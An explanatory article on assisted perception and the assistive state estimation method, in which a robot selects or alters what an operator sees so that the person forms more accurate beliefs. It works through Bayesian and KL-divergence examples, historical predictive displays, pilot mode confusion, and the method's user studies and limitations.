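# Assisted perception: choosing what a robot shows so that people understand its state

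## What does a person need to know about a robot's state?

In assisted perception, a robot or a piece of software chooses what the person operating or supervising it sees or hears, so that the person understands the situation more accurately and can make their own decision. The machine can help because it often has better information than the person, either from having more sensors or from keeping exact track of a delay that the person finds hard to allow for. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) named the idea in *Assisted Perception* and introduced its founding method, assistive state estimation (ASE).

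For example, someone on Earth might steer a vehicle on the Moon by watching a television picture. A steering command takes about 1.3 seconds to arrive, and the picture of its result takes another 1.3 seconds to come back. At five miles an hour, the vehicle travels almost six metres before the driver sees the result of a turn of the wheel. The driver has to remember every command of the past 2.6 seconds, work out where those commands will have taken the vehicle, and steer from that imagined position. People do this badly. *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966) cites earlier tests by J. L. Adams in which drivers kept a slow robot vehicle on target 98% of the time with no delay, 55% with a one-second delay and 25% with a two-second delay.

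Delays on Earth are shorter, but they still matter. Companies that run driverless cars employ remote staff to help when a car gets stuck, and the companies' figures for the average one-way delay between car and staff run from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Most of these staff advise the car and do not drive it. Tesla's can take over and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. (Tesla gave no figure for its delay. At that speed a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.)

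### Three things called "state"

Researchers often write that a robot should communicate its "state", and they use the word for at least three different things.

A robot's "state" often means facts about the world that the robot has estimated, such as where the vehicle is or how far it leans. ASE conveys facts of this kind, rather than the machine's inner workings, to help the person estimate the state. Reddy and colleagues designed the method so that the assistant can work without information about the person's goal. The person can choose the action once they have accurate facts.

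Errors about plain facts can be serious. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped opposite a school bus and sent a remote worker the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives no cause. A better display might have helped if the worker misread the scene, but not if the worker pressed the wrong button.

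"State" can also mean the robot's goal. An airline pilot may know the aircraft's exact height and speed and still not know that the autopilot is heading for a target the pilot did not mean to set. A robot's goal can be conveyed by instruments or by the way the robot moves.

A robot's state can also mean its belief about what the person wants. Reddy (2022) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, that users often cannot specify a task in a form a machine can read, so the machine has to infer it from their behaviour. The inference may be wrong without the user having any sign of it. People also assume that machines have inferred things when they have not. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe pilots who entered a new target into the flight computer but did not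 switch on a mode that would act on it. A human colleague would have understood the entry as a request, but the aircraft carried on as before, which surprised the pilots.

All three facts matter for a person's next decision, so in a broad sense all three are state. But a display that conveys one can leave the person ignorant of the others.

### How an observation changes a belief

Neither a driver nor a robot can access the state directly, so each uses observations (an image, a sound, a message, a movement) to form a belief about it. In this literature, a belief means a probability for each possible state.

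Take a vehicle that is either on the road or off it, and a driver who starts out certain that it is on. The driver knows from experience that a turn as sharp as the last one takes the vehicle off the road one time in five. Before any new picture arrives, then, the belief is 80% on and 20% off. Now a picture arrives with grass along its lower edge. Suppose that such pictures appear 90% of the time when the vehicle is off the road and 30% of the time when it is on. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing that picture in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

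- off the road: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- on the road: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- new probability of being off the road: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) ≈ 0.43

When there are few possible states, ASE uses the same two steps. It predicts the effect of the last action, then corrects that prediction with the new observation. For images, it instead uses a neural network to estimate the state from observations and actions.

Suppose instead that the picture was taken before the turn and shows no grass. A driver who allows for the delay learns nothing about the turn from it and still puts the chance of being off the road at 20%. A driver who thinks the picture is current reasons that a view without grass appears 70% of the time on the road and 10% of the time off it, and lowers the estimate to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.56), or about 3%. The two drivers started from the same belief and differ only in how they interpret pictures.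 To help a driver, an assistant has to predict that interpretation. Researchers call such a prediction a user model.

Real people have behaved like the second driver. In a driving game that Reddy and colleagues adapted, the picture alternated between five fresh frames and five repeats of the last one. Players could clearly tell there was a delay, but they steered as if there were none.

### How far apart two beliefs are

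ASE needs a number for the gap between two beliefs, and it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. One belief serves as the reference. For each state, take the reference probability and multiply it by the natural logarithm of the reference probability divided by the stand-in's probability, then add up the results. With the careful driver's belief as the reference (20% off, 80% on) and the misled driver's as the stand-in (3.4% off, 96.6% on):

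0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.034) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.966) ≈ 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20

Identical beliefs score zero. A driver who is even surer, giving only a 1% chance of being off the road, scores 0.43. A driver who has ruled out being off the road scores infinity, because the reference gives a real chance to something that the stand-in treats as impossible. The order of the beliefs also matters, since swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.12.

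ASE takes the assistant's belief as the reference and searches for the observation expected to bring the score closest to zero. With this reference, the score heavily penalises a person for dismissing a possibility that the assistant considers likely. If the assistant's belief is wrong, a person with a perfect score shares the error. The score also ignores the stakes, so a mistake about a cliff edge counts no more than an equally probable mistake about a patch of grass.

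### Reading beliefs off mistakes

Nobody can observe a person's beliefs directly, so researchers infer them from what the person does. This requires an assumption that links beliefs to actions, and a common one is that people act sensibly given what they believe. Reddy applies this assumption to an operator who uses a joystick to fly a quadcopter with a camera in search of a herd of animals. The operator sees an image, updates an estimate of where the quadcopter is and how many animals are nearby, and then pushes the stick. An operator who is trying to do the right thing may still push the stick badly because they misread the image or misunderstand how the quadcopter responds.

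ASE calculates the probability of an action by averaging the chance that a competent driver would choose it in each state, weighted by the actual driver's belief in that state. Suppose a competent driver steers back 95% of the time when off the road and 5% of the time when on it. The careful driver above, at 20%, then steers back with probability 0.23, and the misled driver with probability 0.08. A single missing correction does little to distinguish them, but twenty such turns without a correction favour, by about 34 to 1, the hypothesis that this driver treats old pictures as current. ASE likewise fits its user model by searching for the version of the person's belief updating that makes the recorded actions most probable.

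Inferring a person's belief from their actions requires knowing their goal. A driver who heads left may think that the road bends left, or may want to go left, and the movement alone is not enough to tell which. Earlier work commonly assumed that people's actions were close to optimal and inferred the goal. Reddy and colleagues instead infer the belief, and assume that the assistant learns after each attempt what the person was trying to do.

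But the weighted average describes a driver who acts as if one particular state were true. It doesn't naturally account for actions that make sense only because the driver is unsure, such as stopping to look, which people who work with delays often do.

### Predictive displays

*Effects of Time Delay in the Visual Feedback Loop* (Leslie, 1966) describes experiments in which Ferrell had people control a remote manipulator through delays of up to three seconds. Eight of the nine operators independently adopted the strategy of making one move and waiting to see the result before making the next. This let them do difficult work accurately, but slowly. Drivers on a continuous course had less freedom to wait, though some tried to create pauses by steering in bursts.

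The other remedy was to change the picture the driver saw. In 1963 P. W. Braisted at Stanford tested a "predictor" so that drivers didn't have to work out in their heads where the vehicle would go. An analog computer combined the steering commands of the last 2.6 seconds and marked on the screen where the vehicle would be once they had all taken effect. The driver steered the marker and let the vehicle follow. Drivers could manage courses at nearly 5 miles an hour with the marker, compared with no more than 2 without it. Braisted concluded that people could drive almost as well with the predictor as they could with no delay.

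A larger test gave less favorable results. Leslie and colleagues had 30 people steer a simulated lunar vehicle at four speeds over four kinds of terrain. Each person drove with no delay, with a delay of 2.6 seconds, and with the same delay plus the marker. The experimenters delayed the commands and kept the picture live, so drivers waited as long to see the effect of a turn as they would on the Moon, but they weren't looking at an old picture. The marker improved steering in every condition. Yet on flat ground at 5 miles an hour, the variance of the drivers' position on the road, a measure of how widely they wandered, was 127 times the no-delay figure without the marker and 45 times with it.

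Most of the drivers thought the marker was of little or no help. Leslie and colleagues suspected that the drivers were frustrated at failing to keep the marker on the road, even while the vehicle itself was doing well. People can benefit from an altered display without noticing, so their opinion of it is weak evidence about whether it works.

Later engineers applied the idea to robot arms. Bejczy, Kim and Venema (1990), in *The phantom robot*, drew a computer-generated arm over the camera's view of the real one. The drawn arm responded to the operator's commands at once, and the real arm followed after the delay. The display helped considerably in a preliminary test, but the test involved only simple tapping, and they judged that general three-dimensional work would need two views or a stereoscopic picture. Such a display is an early form of what ASE calls a synthetic observation, which the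 machine selects or alters before the person sees it.

### Losing track of the mode

A marker on the road shows a driver where the vehicle will be. Airline pilots had a different problem: they had trouble knowing what the automation was doing. By the early 1990s, a flight computer could fly most of a journey in any of many modes, and the same input could have different effects depending on the mode. The mode sometimes changed without any action by the pilot.

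Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots through an hour's flight in a Boeing 737 simulator. Just before take-off, they asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting it, the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection. They were only describing the procedure, and a few might have held the levers back by hand if they had performed it. Still, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the thrust. Some of those pilots could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing, so they had the knowledge but had failed to use it when asked about the abort.

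Sarter and Woods link the same kind of confusion to the 1990 crash at Bangalore. By their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude at a moment when doing so also switched the aircraft into a descent with its engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods blame gaps in pilots' understanding of the modes, and also displays that scattered the indications over several screens and left pilots to interpret them. The crew needed to know what the autopilot was going to do next as well as how high the aircraft was.

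### Attention and time

Showing people more information also demands more of their attention. The pilots' extra work of tracking modes tended to fall in the busiest phases of a flight, such as the final approach. Sarter and Woods considered systems that would interrupt the pilot to query a doubtful input, but saw that a system unable to tell what the pilot intended would have to question almost everything, and would do so at the wrong moments. Attention is even scarcer when one person serves many machines. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for roughly every 43 cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, they answer requests as they come in rather than watching the cars continuously. A worker who takes a request therefore has to work out the situation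 on an unfamiliar street from scratch.

Understanding a robot's state takes time, and the state can change in the meantime. Ferrell's operators could wait because nothing moved until they moved it. A car in traffic cannot wait in the same way, because the vehicles around it keep moving. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that a car will typically pull over to the side of the road if it cannot reach its remote staff quickly enough.

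## How does an assistant choose what to show?

A remote worker with a few seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar street cannot take in everything the car has recorded, so the car's software has to select what to show. ASE selects by searching through the observations the assistant could show.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a phone that guides a blind person through a building. The phone's camera detects nearby objects, and its speaker can name them. Someone who remembers where things are can use a name to narrow down their position. If they hear "sofa", they know they are somewhere with a sofa in view. A list of every visible object would overwhelm them, so the assistant names one at a time and has to choose one that helps them work out where they are.

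### One round of the method

The assistant repeats the first four steps at every moment of a task attempt and does the fifth when the attempt ends.

1. The assistant receives the true observation from the environment and updates its own belief about the state.
2. For each observation it could show, it uses the user model to predict what the person would believe afterwards.
3. It calculates the KL divergence between its own belief and each predicted belief, and shows the observation with the smallest result.
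4. The person takes in that observation, updates their belief and acts, which changes the state.
5. After the attempt, the person tells the assistant what they were trying to do. The assistant adds the attempt to its records and fits the user model again.

In symbols, the assistant shows

õₜ = arg min over õ of KL( b(sₜ | o₀…oₜ, a₀…aₜ₋₁) ‖ b̂(sₜ | õ₀…õₜ₋₁, õ, a₀…aₜ₋₁) )

Here s is the state, o is a true observation, õ is a synthetic one, and a is an action by the person. Subscripts mark time steps. The assistant's belief is b, and b̂ is the user model's prediction of the person's belief. "Arg min" means the õ that makes the divergence smallest.

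The assistant's belief draws on every true observation so far, while the person's draws only on what the assistant has shown them. The assistant therefore has to keep a record of its past messages. During the search, its own belief stays fixed and only its prediction of the person's belief varies.

How the assistant searches depends on what it can show. If it has a few dozen objects it could name, it can try them all. In a lunar-landing game that Reddy and colleagues used, the assistant could change only the angle of a tilt indicator, and the user model was a smooth curve linking the angle on the screen to the angle the player infers. The assistant uses the curve to find the screen angle that would make the player infer the real tilt. If a player inferred two-thirds of whatever angle was shown, the assistant would set the indicator to 15 degrees for a real tilt of 10.

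For images, ASE describes the state as a list of numbers and each belief as a bell curve of fixed width around a best guess. The KL divergence between two such curves depends only on the distance between their centres, so the assistant looks for a picture that moves the person's best guess towards its own. This makes the search manageable, but a curve of fixed width cannot represent confidence, so the method cannot distinguish a hesitant correct guess from a certain one.

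### Four rooms

Suppose a person is in a building with four rooms, A to D, and thinks they are equally likely to be in any of them. The assistant knows the person is in A. It can name a plant, which is visible from A, B and C, or a piano, which is visible only from A.

Because the assistant is certain of A, the KL divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the person gives to A. Naming the plant rules out D, and the person then gives A a probability of 1/3, so the divergence is ln 3, or about 1.10. Naming the piano makes the person certain of A, which reduces the divergence to zero, so the assistant names the piano.

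If the person does not know where the piano is, they learn nothing from the word "piano". They still give A one chance in four, so the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39, and the plant becomes the better choice.

| Object named | Divergence if the person knows where the piano is | Divergence if they do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Piano | 0 | 1.39 |

The building and the assistant's belief are the same in both columns. Only the user model differs, and it reverses the choice.

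The user model can also account for limited attention. In some simulations, Reddy and colleagues modelled a user who ignores any message that mentions more than one object. For such a user, the message "plant and piano" leaves the divergence at 1.39, so the assistant keeps its messages short without a separate penalty for length.

The method also works when the assistant is unsure. Suppose its camera image is blurred and it gives A and B even odds. If it names the plant, the person assigns a probability of one third to each of A, B and C, and the divergence is ln 1.5, or 0.41. If it named the piano, a person who knows where the piano is would rule out B, and the divergence would be infinite. So the assistant names the plant, and the person stays unsure as well.

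Reddy and colleagues built a larger version of this problem for their experiments. A user moved around a grid of 25 squares and could face four ways, giving 100 possible states. Of the building's 78 objects, 26 stood in one place each but were missing from the user's map, 26 were on the map in several places, and 26 were on the map in one place. The user model had one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1, which set how much weight the user gave to the objects missing from the map. The assistant started at θ = 1, as if the user knew every object, and had to learn that the right value was 0.

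### Why the assistant need not know the task

The formula contains no goal, reward or list of good and bad actions, so it doesn't depend on what the person wants. Someone who learns that they are in room A can use that information to reach the kitchen or leave the building, and can change their mind on the way without telling the assistant.

An assistant that does know the task can be more selective. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, first presented in 1995, Horvitz and Barry (2013) score information by its effect on a decision. They worked on displays for NASA Mission Control engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If a fault appears while an engine is firing, the engineer must decide whether to let the engine run, stop it or send its fuel to other engines. The software finds the best action given what is already on the screen, then the best action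 with one more reading added, and judges both actions by all the evidence it has. The reading's value is the difference in expected outcome, which is zero if the reading would not change the action.

The two measures can give different results for the four rooms. Suppose that going forward is correct in A and turning is correct in the other three, and that a person who does not know where the piano is always picks the move more likely to be correct. Hearing "plant" raises the probability they give A from one in four to one in three, but they turn either way. The word therefore has no value by Horvitz and Barry's measure. However, it reduces the KL divergence from 1.39 to 1.10, which is progress by ASE's measure, and it would become useful if a later clue ruled out B and C.

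*MindHelper* (2026) describes an even more selective robot. It tracks whether a person has a false belief, but acts only when the belief stops them from completing a task. In one example, a man is wrong about where an apple is, and the robot waits until he has failed to find it before taking it out of the refrigerator and handing it to him. A robot like this disturbs people less than one that corrects every error, but it has to work out what they are trying to do, and it leaves them with false beliefs that may matter later.

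Task-specific methods suit settings like Mission Control, where there are few possible decisions and experts can put a value on each outcome. Experts there could also build the user models by hand. The people who trained flight engineers started from a full model of how engine faults produce sensor readings, then removed the distinctions a trainee would not yet have learned. Horvitz and Barry were concerned about how much work this took and hoped later systems would learn such models from data.

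### Learning from what the user does

ASE learns its user model from people's actions. Its rule for predicting an action is the weighted average over states that links a driver's steering to the driver's belief:

p(a | history; θ) = sum over states s of π(a | s) × b_θ(s | history)

The policy π is the probability that a competent person with this goal would take action a in state s. The belief b_θ is what the person would think if θ described how they interpret observations. Here θ can be one number or many.

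In the four-room example, forward is correct only in A. Suppose people choose the wrong move 10% of the time even when they know where they are. The assistant says "piano" to a person in A, and the person turns.

- If the person knows where the piano is, they are certain of A, and turning was a slip. The probability is 0.1.
- If they do not, they give each room one chance in four. The probability of turning is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.7.

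The turn is therefore 7 times as likely under "does not know the piano" as under "knows the piano". Going forward would have had a probability of 0.9 under "knows the piano" and 0.3 under "does not know the piano", a ratio of 3 to 1 in the other direction.

To combine many actions, ASE adds up the logarithms of their probabilities over every moment of every recorded attempt, and picks the θ with the highest total:

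θ̂ = arg max over θ of the sum of log p(a | history; θ)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. One turn and two moves forward have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if the person knows the piano and 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063 if they do not. The assistant concludes that the person knows it, although the odds are only 9 to 7.

ASE treats the winning θ as certain, which can lead it to give up on a useful clue too early. Suppose the record is two turns and three moves forward. If both explanations were equally likely at the start, the chance that the person does not know the piano is now about 64%, so ASE switches to the plant. An assistant that averaged over both possibilities would expect naming the piano to leave a divergence of 0.64 × 1.39, or about 0.89, which is better than the 1.10 from the plant. It would not switch until it was 79% sure that the person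 did not know the piano.

The designer also has to decide which values of θ the search may consider. In two of their four tasks, Reddy and colleagues assumed they already knew how users would misread the display, so they had nothing to fit. They fitted one number in the grid task and two in the landing game. In a simulation they fitted a neural network, which makes few assumptions about the user but needs far more data.

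Even one number, θ, was hard to learn from one person's data. In the grid task, Reddy and colleagues found each participant's record too noisy, so they pooled it with the records of earlier participants. With the pooled data, ASE arrived at θ = 0. Pooling was safe because the researchers had given everyone the same incomplete map. In a real building, each person would remember different objects, so a pooled model would not describe any one person exactly.

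### What the method assumes

ASE can choose a message without knowing the task, but it needs to know the task to learn from the person's response. Suppose the person who turned in room A had a different goal, for which turning was correct in A and going forward was correct elsewhere. A person who knew the piano would then turn with probability 0.9, and one who did not would turn with probability 0.3. The turn, which was 7 to 1 evidence against knowing the piano, would now be 3 to 1 evidence for it. Asking people for their goal after each attempt avoids the problem, and is easy when the answer is a place on a map. It is harder when the person has to write down a reward function (a formula that scores every outcome) or changed their mind halfway through.

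The person must also be competent at everything except judging the state. Reddy's quadcopter operator might misread the image or misunderstand how the machine responds, but ASE allows only for the first mistake. Someone might hear "piano", know they are in A, and wrongly think that going forward will take them away from their goal. When they turn, the assistant infers that they don't know where the piano is. It switches to the plant, which tells them less about where they are and doesn't correct their mistake.

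A model that leaves out the real cause of an action will tend to attribute the action to another cause. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that had to reach a target but could judge its own position well only near a light. The agent went to the light first and then to the target. An onlooker might think it went to the light for information or because it liked the light. Their method, which tracks the agent's beliefs, correctly attributed the detour to poor perception. A comparison method that did not track beliefs attributed it to a preference for that side of the room. Adding more possible causes to a model does not fully solve the problem because, as Straub and colleagues point out, more unknowns also mean more combinations that explain the same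 behaviour.

Reddy and colleagues say that the assistant's estimate of the state only has to be more accurate than the user's, not perfect. In their driving game, the assistant received the same late pictures as the player, and its only advantage was that it predicted the car's position better. But "more accurate" here means more accurate on average. Suppose the assistant identifies the right room 80% of the time and the person 60%, and their errors are independent. If the person always ends up sharing the assistant's belief, they will be right 80% of the time, but they will now be wrong in the 12% of cases where they would have been right and the assistant was wrong. ASE cannot spot those cases because its user model covers only what the assistant has shown and what the person has done. It leaves out the traffic noise that tells a person they are near the street. Horvitz and Barry planned,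 as future work, to have their software recognise when a human was likely to understand the situation better than it did.

The two beliefs can also be compared only if they cover the same set of states. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) makes this assumption explicit for a robot that talks about its plans. The robot keeps one model of its own beliefs and intentions and a second, with the same variables, of what the user thinks they are. It uses cross-entropy to compare the two models as they would be after each thing it might say. If the robot's own belief is fixed, cross-entropy differs from KL divergence by a constant, so both measures pick the same sentence. The comparison works only if the user thinks about the robot in the same terms as the robot's model. For example, a person who believes that a four-room building has three rooms has no probability for the fourth, rather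 than a wrong one.

ASE chooses greedily, which means that it picks the best message for this moment without considering what it could say next. Take a person who stands still in room A of a building with seven rooms, all equally likely, and three objects that the assistant could name:

- a clock, visible from A, B and C
- a lamp, visible from A, B, D and E
- a mirror, visible from A, C, F and G

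The greedy assistant names the clock first, because that leaves only three rooms. Whichever object it names second, two rooms remain, for a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. If it had named the lamp first, four rooms would have remained, but naming the mirror next would have made the person certain of A. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, however. Miura and Zilberstein, who study agents that influence an observer's belief through both actions and messages, show that finding the best plan is intractable in the worst case, partly because the observer's belief depends on the whole history. Horvitz and Barry suggest looking only one or a few steps ahead.

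Finally, ASE assumes that people keep interpreting observations as they did before the assistant began choosing them. But a person who noticed that the assistant always says "piano" in room A would take "plant" to mean that they were somewhere else. Reddy and colleagues say that, in practice, adapting tends to improve users' performance.

### Mistaking carelessness for a false belief

A person may turn in room A because they do not know where the piano is, or because they were not paying attention. The assistant sees the same turn either way. It allows for slips only at the rate built into the policy, which is 10% in the four-room example, so it can mistake a person who slips more often for one who does not know where the piano is.

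Suppose the assistant says "piano" three times to someone who knows where it is. Two wrong moves are enough for the assistant to conclude that the person doesn't know. Each wrong move multiplies the odds of ignorance by 7 and the one right move divides them by 3, which gives odds of about 16 to 1. If the person slips 10% of the time, as the assistant expects, it makes this mistake in about 3% of cases. If the person's attention also lapses a quarter of the time, and they then choose at random, they make the wrong move 20% of the time and the assistant misjudges them in about 10% of cases. If their attention lapses half the time, it misjudges them in 22% of cases.

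More data would correct most of these errors, but not all. In this example, someone who makes the wrong move more than about 36% of the time looks more ignorant the longer the assistant watches. Only a very inattentive person would be wrong that often. But if θ can take values between no knowledge and full knowledge, milder carelessness also causes a lasting error. An intermediate value best fits a person who makes the wrong move 20% of the time, so the assistant will underrate what they know however long it watches.

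Psychologists have the same problem when they measure people's hearing or eyesight. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, simulated a listener whose true threshold, the smallest difference they could reliably hear, was 10 units. Even when the listener was fully attentive, a common short test put the threshold at 14.1 units on average. When the listener guessed at random on 10% of trials, the average rose to 16.5. Such lapses are common in practice. Schoolchildren in an earlier study failed 19% of trials that should have been easy. Two groups with identical hearing, one fully attentive and one lapsing on 10% of trials, would show a statistically significant difference with only 15 people in the lapsing group.

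Witton and colleagues also point out that nobody can detect a lapse from the data alone, because a wrong answer looks the same whatever caused it.

ASE's usual model of mistakes can make the confusion worse. In Reddy's general formula, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the user, so mistakes are rarer when they lose the user more value. A difference in value of 2.2 between two moves gives the 10% error rate of the example, and a difference of 4.6 gives 1%. But distracted people do not necessarily make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the stakes in the four rooms were high enough for a 1% error rate, a single absent-minded turn would favour ignorance by about 75 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. Reddy's thesis warns about this kind of error in a related problem, where an analyst who treats systematic mistakes as random noise can misread what a person wants.

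One remedy is to test for carelessness directly, as psychologists do with "catch trials", which are so easy that only an inattentive person should fail them. An assistant could sometimes name an object whose location the person certainly knows, such as the front door they came in by. Someone who makes mistakes as often after "front door" as after "piano" is probably careless, while someone who makes them only after "piano" probably doesn't know where the piano is.

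But catch trials are not conclusive. Witton and colleagues note that an unusually easy question can draw a person's attention and so hide the lapses it is meant to reveal. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* adds that people can fail even the easiest trials because their perception is poor, so it counts as lapses only the errors that would remain no matter how clear the signal became. The assistant also has to be right about which objects the person certainly knows, which is the kind of fact it was trying to learn.

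Another approach relies less on actions. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) predicts what a person believes from what they could see. A robot with a camera keeps its own record of where objects are, and updates its estimate of the person's beliefs using only the objects that were visible to them. The person's accidental actions do not affect this estimate. But the method can be wrong about someone who looked straight at the piano and did not notice it, and their actions would then be better evidence.

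Forgetting is a third possible reason for the turn. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models users who see an object, have to remember it, and then choose a path that depends on it. At every step, each user has some probability of forgetting what they saw, and this probability differs between users. The assistant estimates it from the user's moves, updating after each one, whereas ASE waits until the end of the attempt. In one run the true probability was 0.4, but for a while 0.6 explained the moves about as well. On average the method removed 90% of its initial error within 45 moves, but it did worse when the users' choices were very random. All the users were simulated, and the assistant was told what kind of forgetting to look for.

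The right diagnosis matters because each problem needs a different response. Someone who does not know where the piano is needs a different landmark, while a distracted person may only need to hear the same one again. Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant that could stay silent, remind the user of what they had seen, or tell them what to do, with a larger penalty for more direct help. It mostly stayed silent for users with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users just before they had to choose, and gave direct instructions to those who would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

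A wrong inference about what a person knows can also be hard to correct. Once ASE infers that a person does not know the piano, it names the plant instead whenever the plant scores better. The person then has no chance to show that they do know the piano, and the misleading records stay in the assistant's data. This problem did not arise in Reddy and colleagues' grid task, because they trained the model partly on attempts in which the assistant still assumed that users knew every object and kept naming the unfamiliar ones. An assistant that learned only from its own choices would sometimes have to name the piano even when it predicted that the plant would help more.

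## Did people perform better when shown altered observations?

Reddy and colleagues tested ASE in 2020 on 12 people, 11 of them men, with an average age of 25. Each person did four computer tasks: recognising handwritten digits, driving a car in a video game, navigating a grid, and keeping a lunar lander level. In the first two tasks, the researchers told the assistant how people would misread the display. In the other two, the assistant learned this from the participants' actions. People did better with ASE in all four tasks, although in digit recognition the gain over a very simple alternative was small.

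The researchers report the strength of each result as an F statistic, which compares the average difference between two conditions with how much that difference varies from person to person. With 12 people, a display that had no effect would still produce an F above 4.84 about one time in 20.

### Digits and delayed driving

Participants were shown 25 digits, each an image with 28 rows of pixels. They saw one new row at a time and guessed the digit after every row. The assistant had the whole image from the start and chose which row to reveal next. It assumed that people interpreted the rows as its own neural network did, except that they could take in only one row at a time. It tended to begin with rows near the middle and rows that contained a lot of the digit.

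Reddy and colleagues compared ASE with revealing the rows either from top to bottom or in random order. They mixed the three kinds of trial together so that practice would not favour any of them. ASE was clearly better than top to bottom. Average accuracy was 74.2% with ASE and 71.7% without it (F(1,5452) = 7.97). They call the second figure "unassisted", but they also describe the test as comparing ASE with random rows, so 71.7% appears to be the accuracy for random order. Random order is a strong baseline because it soon gives a rough sketch of the whole digit, but people needed fewer rows to recognise the digit with ASE.

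Judging by the number 5452, the researchers seem to have run this test on individual guesses rather than on one average per person. The 12 participants made 8,400 guesses, about 5,600 of them in the two conditions it compared. But someone who guesses "7" after 14 rows will usually guess "7" again after 15, so these guesses amount to far fewer than 5,600 independent pieces of evidence. The result is probably less certain than the statistic makes it look.

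The effect was much larger in the driving study. Players saw a small picture of the car from above and steered left or right with the keyboard. The game ran at 20 steps a second, and the picture froze for about a quarter of a second at a time. During each freeze, the assistant used the player's recent steering to predict the car's current position. A neural network then drew the car in that position, and the player saw this drawing instead of the frozen picture.

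Each player drove three 50-second runs with the predicted pictures and three without, and the researchers varied which came first. The score rewarded players for reaching new stretches of road and penalised them for leaving it. Players scored much higher with the predicted pictures (F(1,11) = 41.01). They could change direction during a freeze, whereas without the predictions they tended to hold the same steering until the picture updated.

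People also noticed the delay less when shown altered observations. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the picture was sometimes delayed fell from 6.83 to 4.25. Their agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75, just below the midpoint, so the game remained hard.

Reddy and colleagues tested delays of up to 20 steps, or about a second, with simulated players. ASE helped most when the delay was long, but scores still fell as the delay grew because the assistant's predictions became less accurate.

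### Biases the assistant had to learn

In the grid task, people could not see where they were. At each step, a line of text named an object in front of them, and a map marked the known locations of that kind of object. The researchers had left a third of the objects off the map. People could turn, move forward or wait for another message, and had 25 steps to reach a goal.

An assistant with the wrong user model, which assumed that people knew every object, kept naming objects that were missing from the map. People rated its guidance no more helpful than messages that no assistant had selected (5.50 and 6.00 out of 7, a difference that was not statistically significant). Once ASE had learned that people ignored the missing objects, it named only objects with a single known location. People then moved towards the goal faster than they did with unselected messages (F(1,11) = 18.02), and rated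 the guidance 6.92.

The grid study was a fairly easy test of learning, however, because the researchers had created the bias and the user model could represent it exactly. They also pooled participants' records, so the study does not show that ASE can infer what one person knows from that person's actions alone.

The lunar lander game involved a bias that players already had. Players fire a left or right thruster to keep a falling craft level, but they tend to land it at an unsafe angle. Reddy and colleagues guessed that players underestimate small tilts and so correct them too late. The researchers made the craft hard to see against the background, which made players rely more on the tilt indicator that the assistant could adjust.

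ASE learned from ten ordinary attempts and five assisted ones by each player. It estimated that players inferred a smaller tilt than the indicator showed, so it exaggerated the tilt on the indicator by an amount fitted to each player. The craft's average tilt fell (F(1,11) = 6.30). Players' ratings of how easily they could tell when the craft was tilted rose from 5.67 to 6.33, but their ratings of whether they could straighten it in time barely changed, from 4.42 to 4.58.

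It is less clear that the exaggeration worked by correcting a false belief. Under the user model, a competent player fires a thruster whenever the craft tilts at all, so a player who saw a slight tilt but reacted slowly or chose to wait would look like one who thought the craft was level. A bigger movement on the screen might make either player react sooner. The researchers also did not try the same exaggeration on everyone, so the study can't show whether fitting it to each player made any difference.

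ASE always came last in the grid and lander studies because it needed the earlier attempts to learn from, so people might have improved through practice. Reddy and colleagues checked this by plotting performance attempt by attempt. Performance stayed roughly level before ASE began and then improved sharply, whereas practice would usually produce a more gradual improvement. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain. The plot doesn't rule out other changes at the same moment, such as people trying harder because they noticed something new.

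### Better beliefs or only better scores?

ASE is supposed to work by making people's beliefs more accurate, but none of the four studies measured those beliefs. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement might have come from another feature of the assistance. In the driving game, for example, the predicted pictures made the video smoother as well as more up to date. A smooth video might be easier to steer by even if it showed the car in slightly the wrong place. The researchers could have tested this with a smooth but inaccurate video, or by pausing the game and asking players to mark where they thought the car was.

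The experiment used simulated users instead of people, because researchers can read a program's beliefs directly. The simulated user had to cross one floor of a house, with 1,640 possible combinations of position and direction. It knew where all the objects were and took the shortest path to its goal, given what it believed. It could take in only one object at a time and had 100 steps to arrive.

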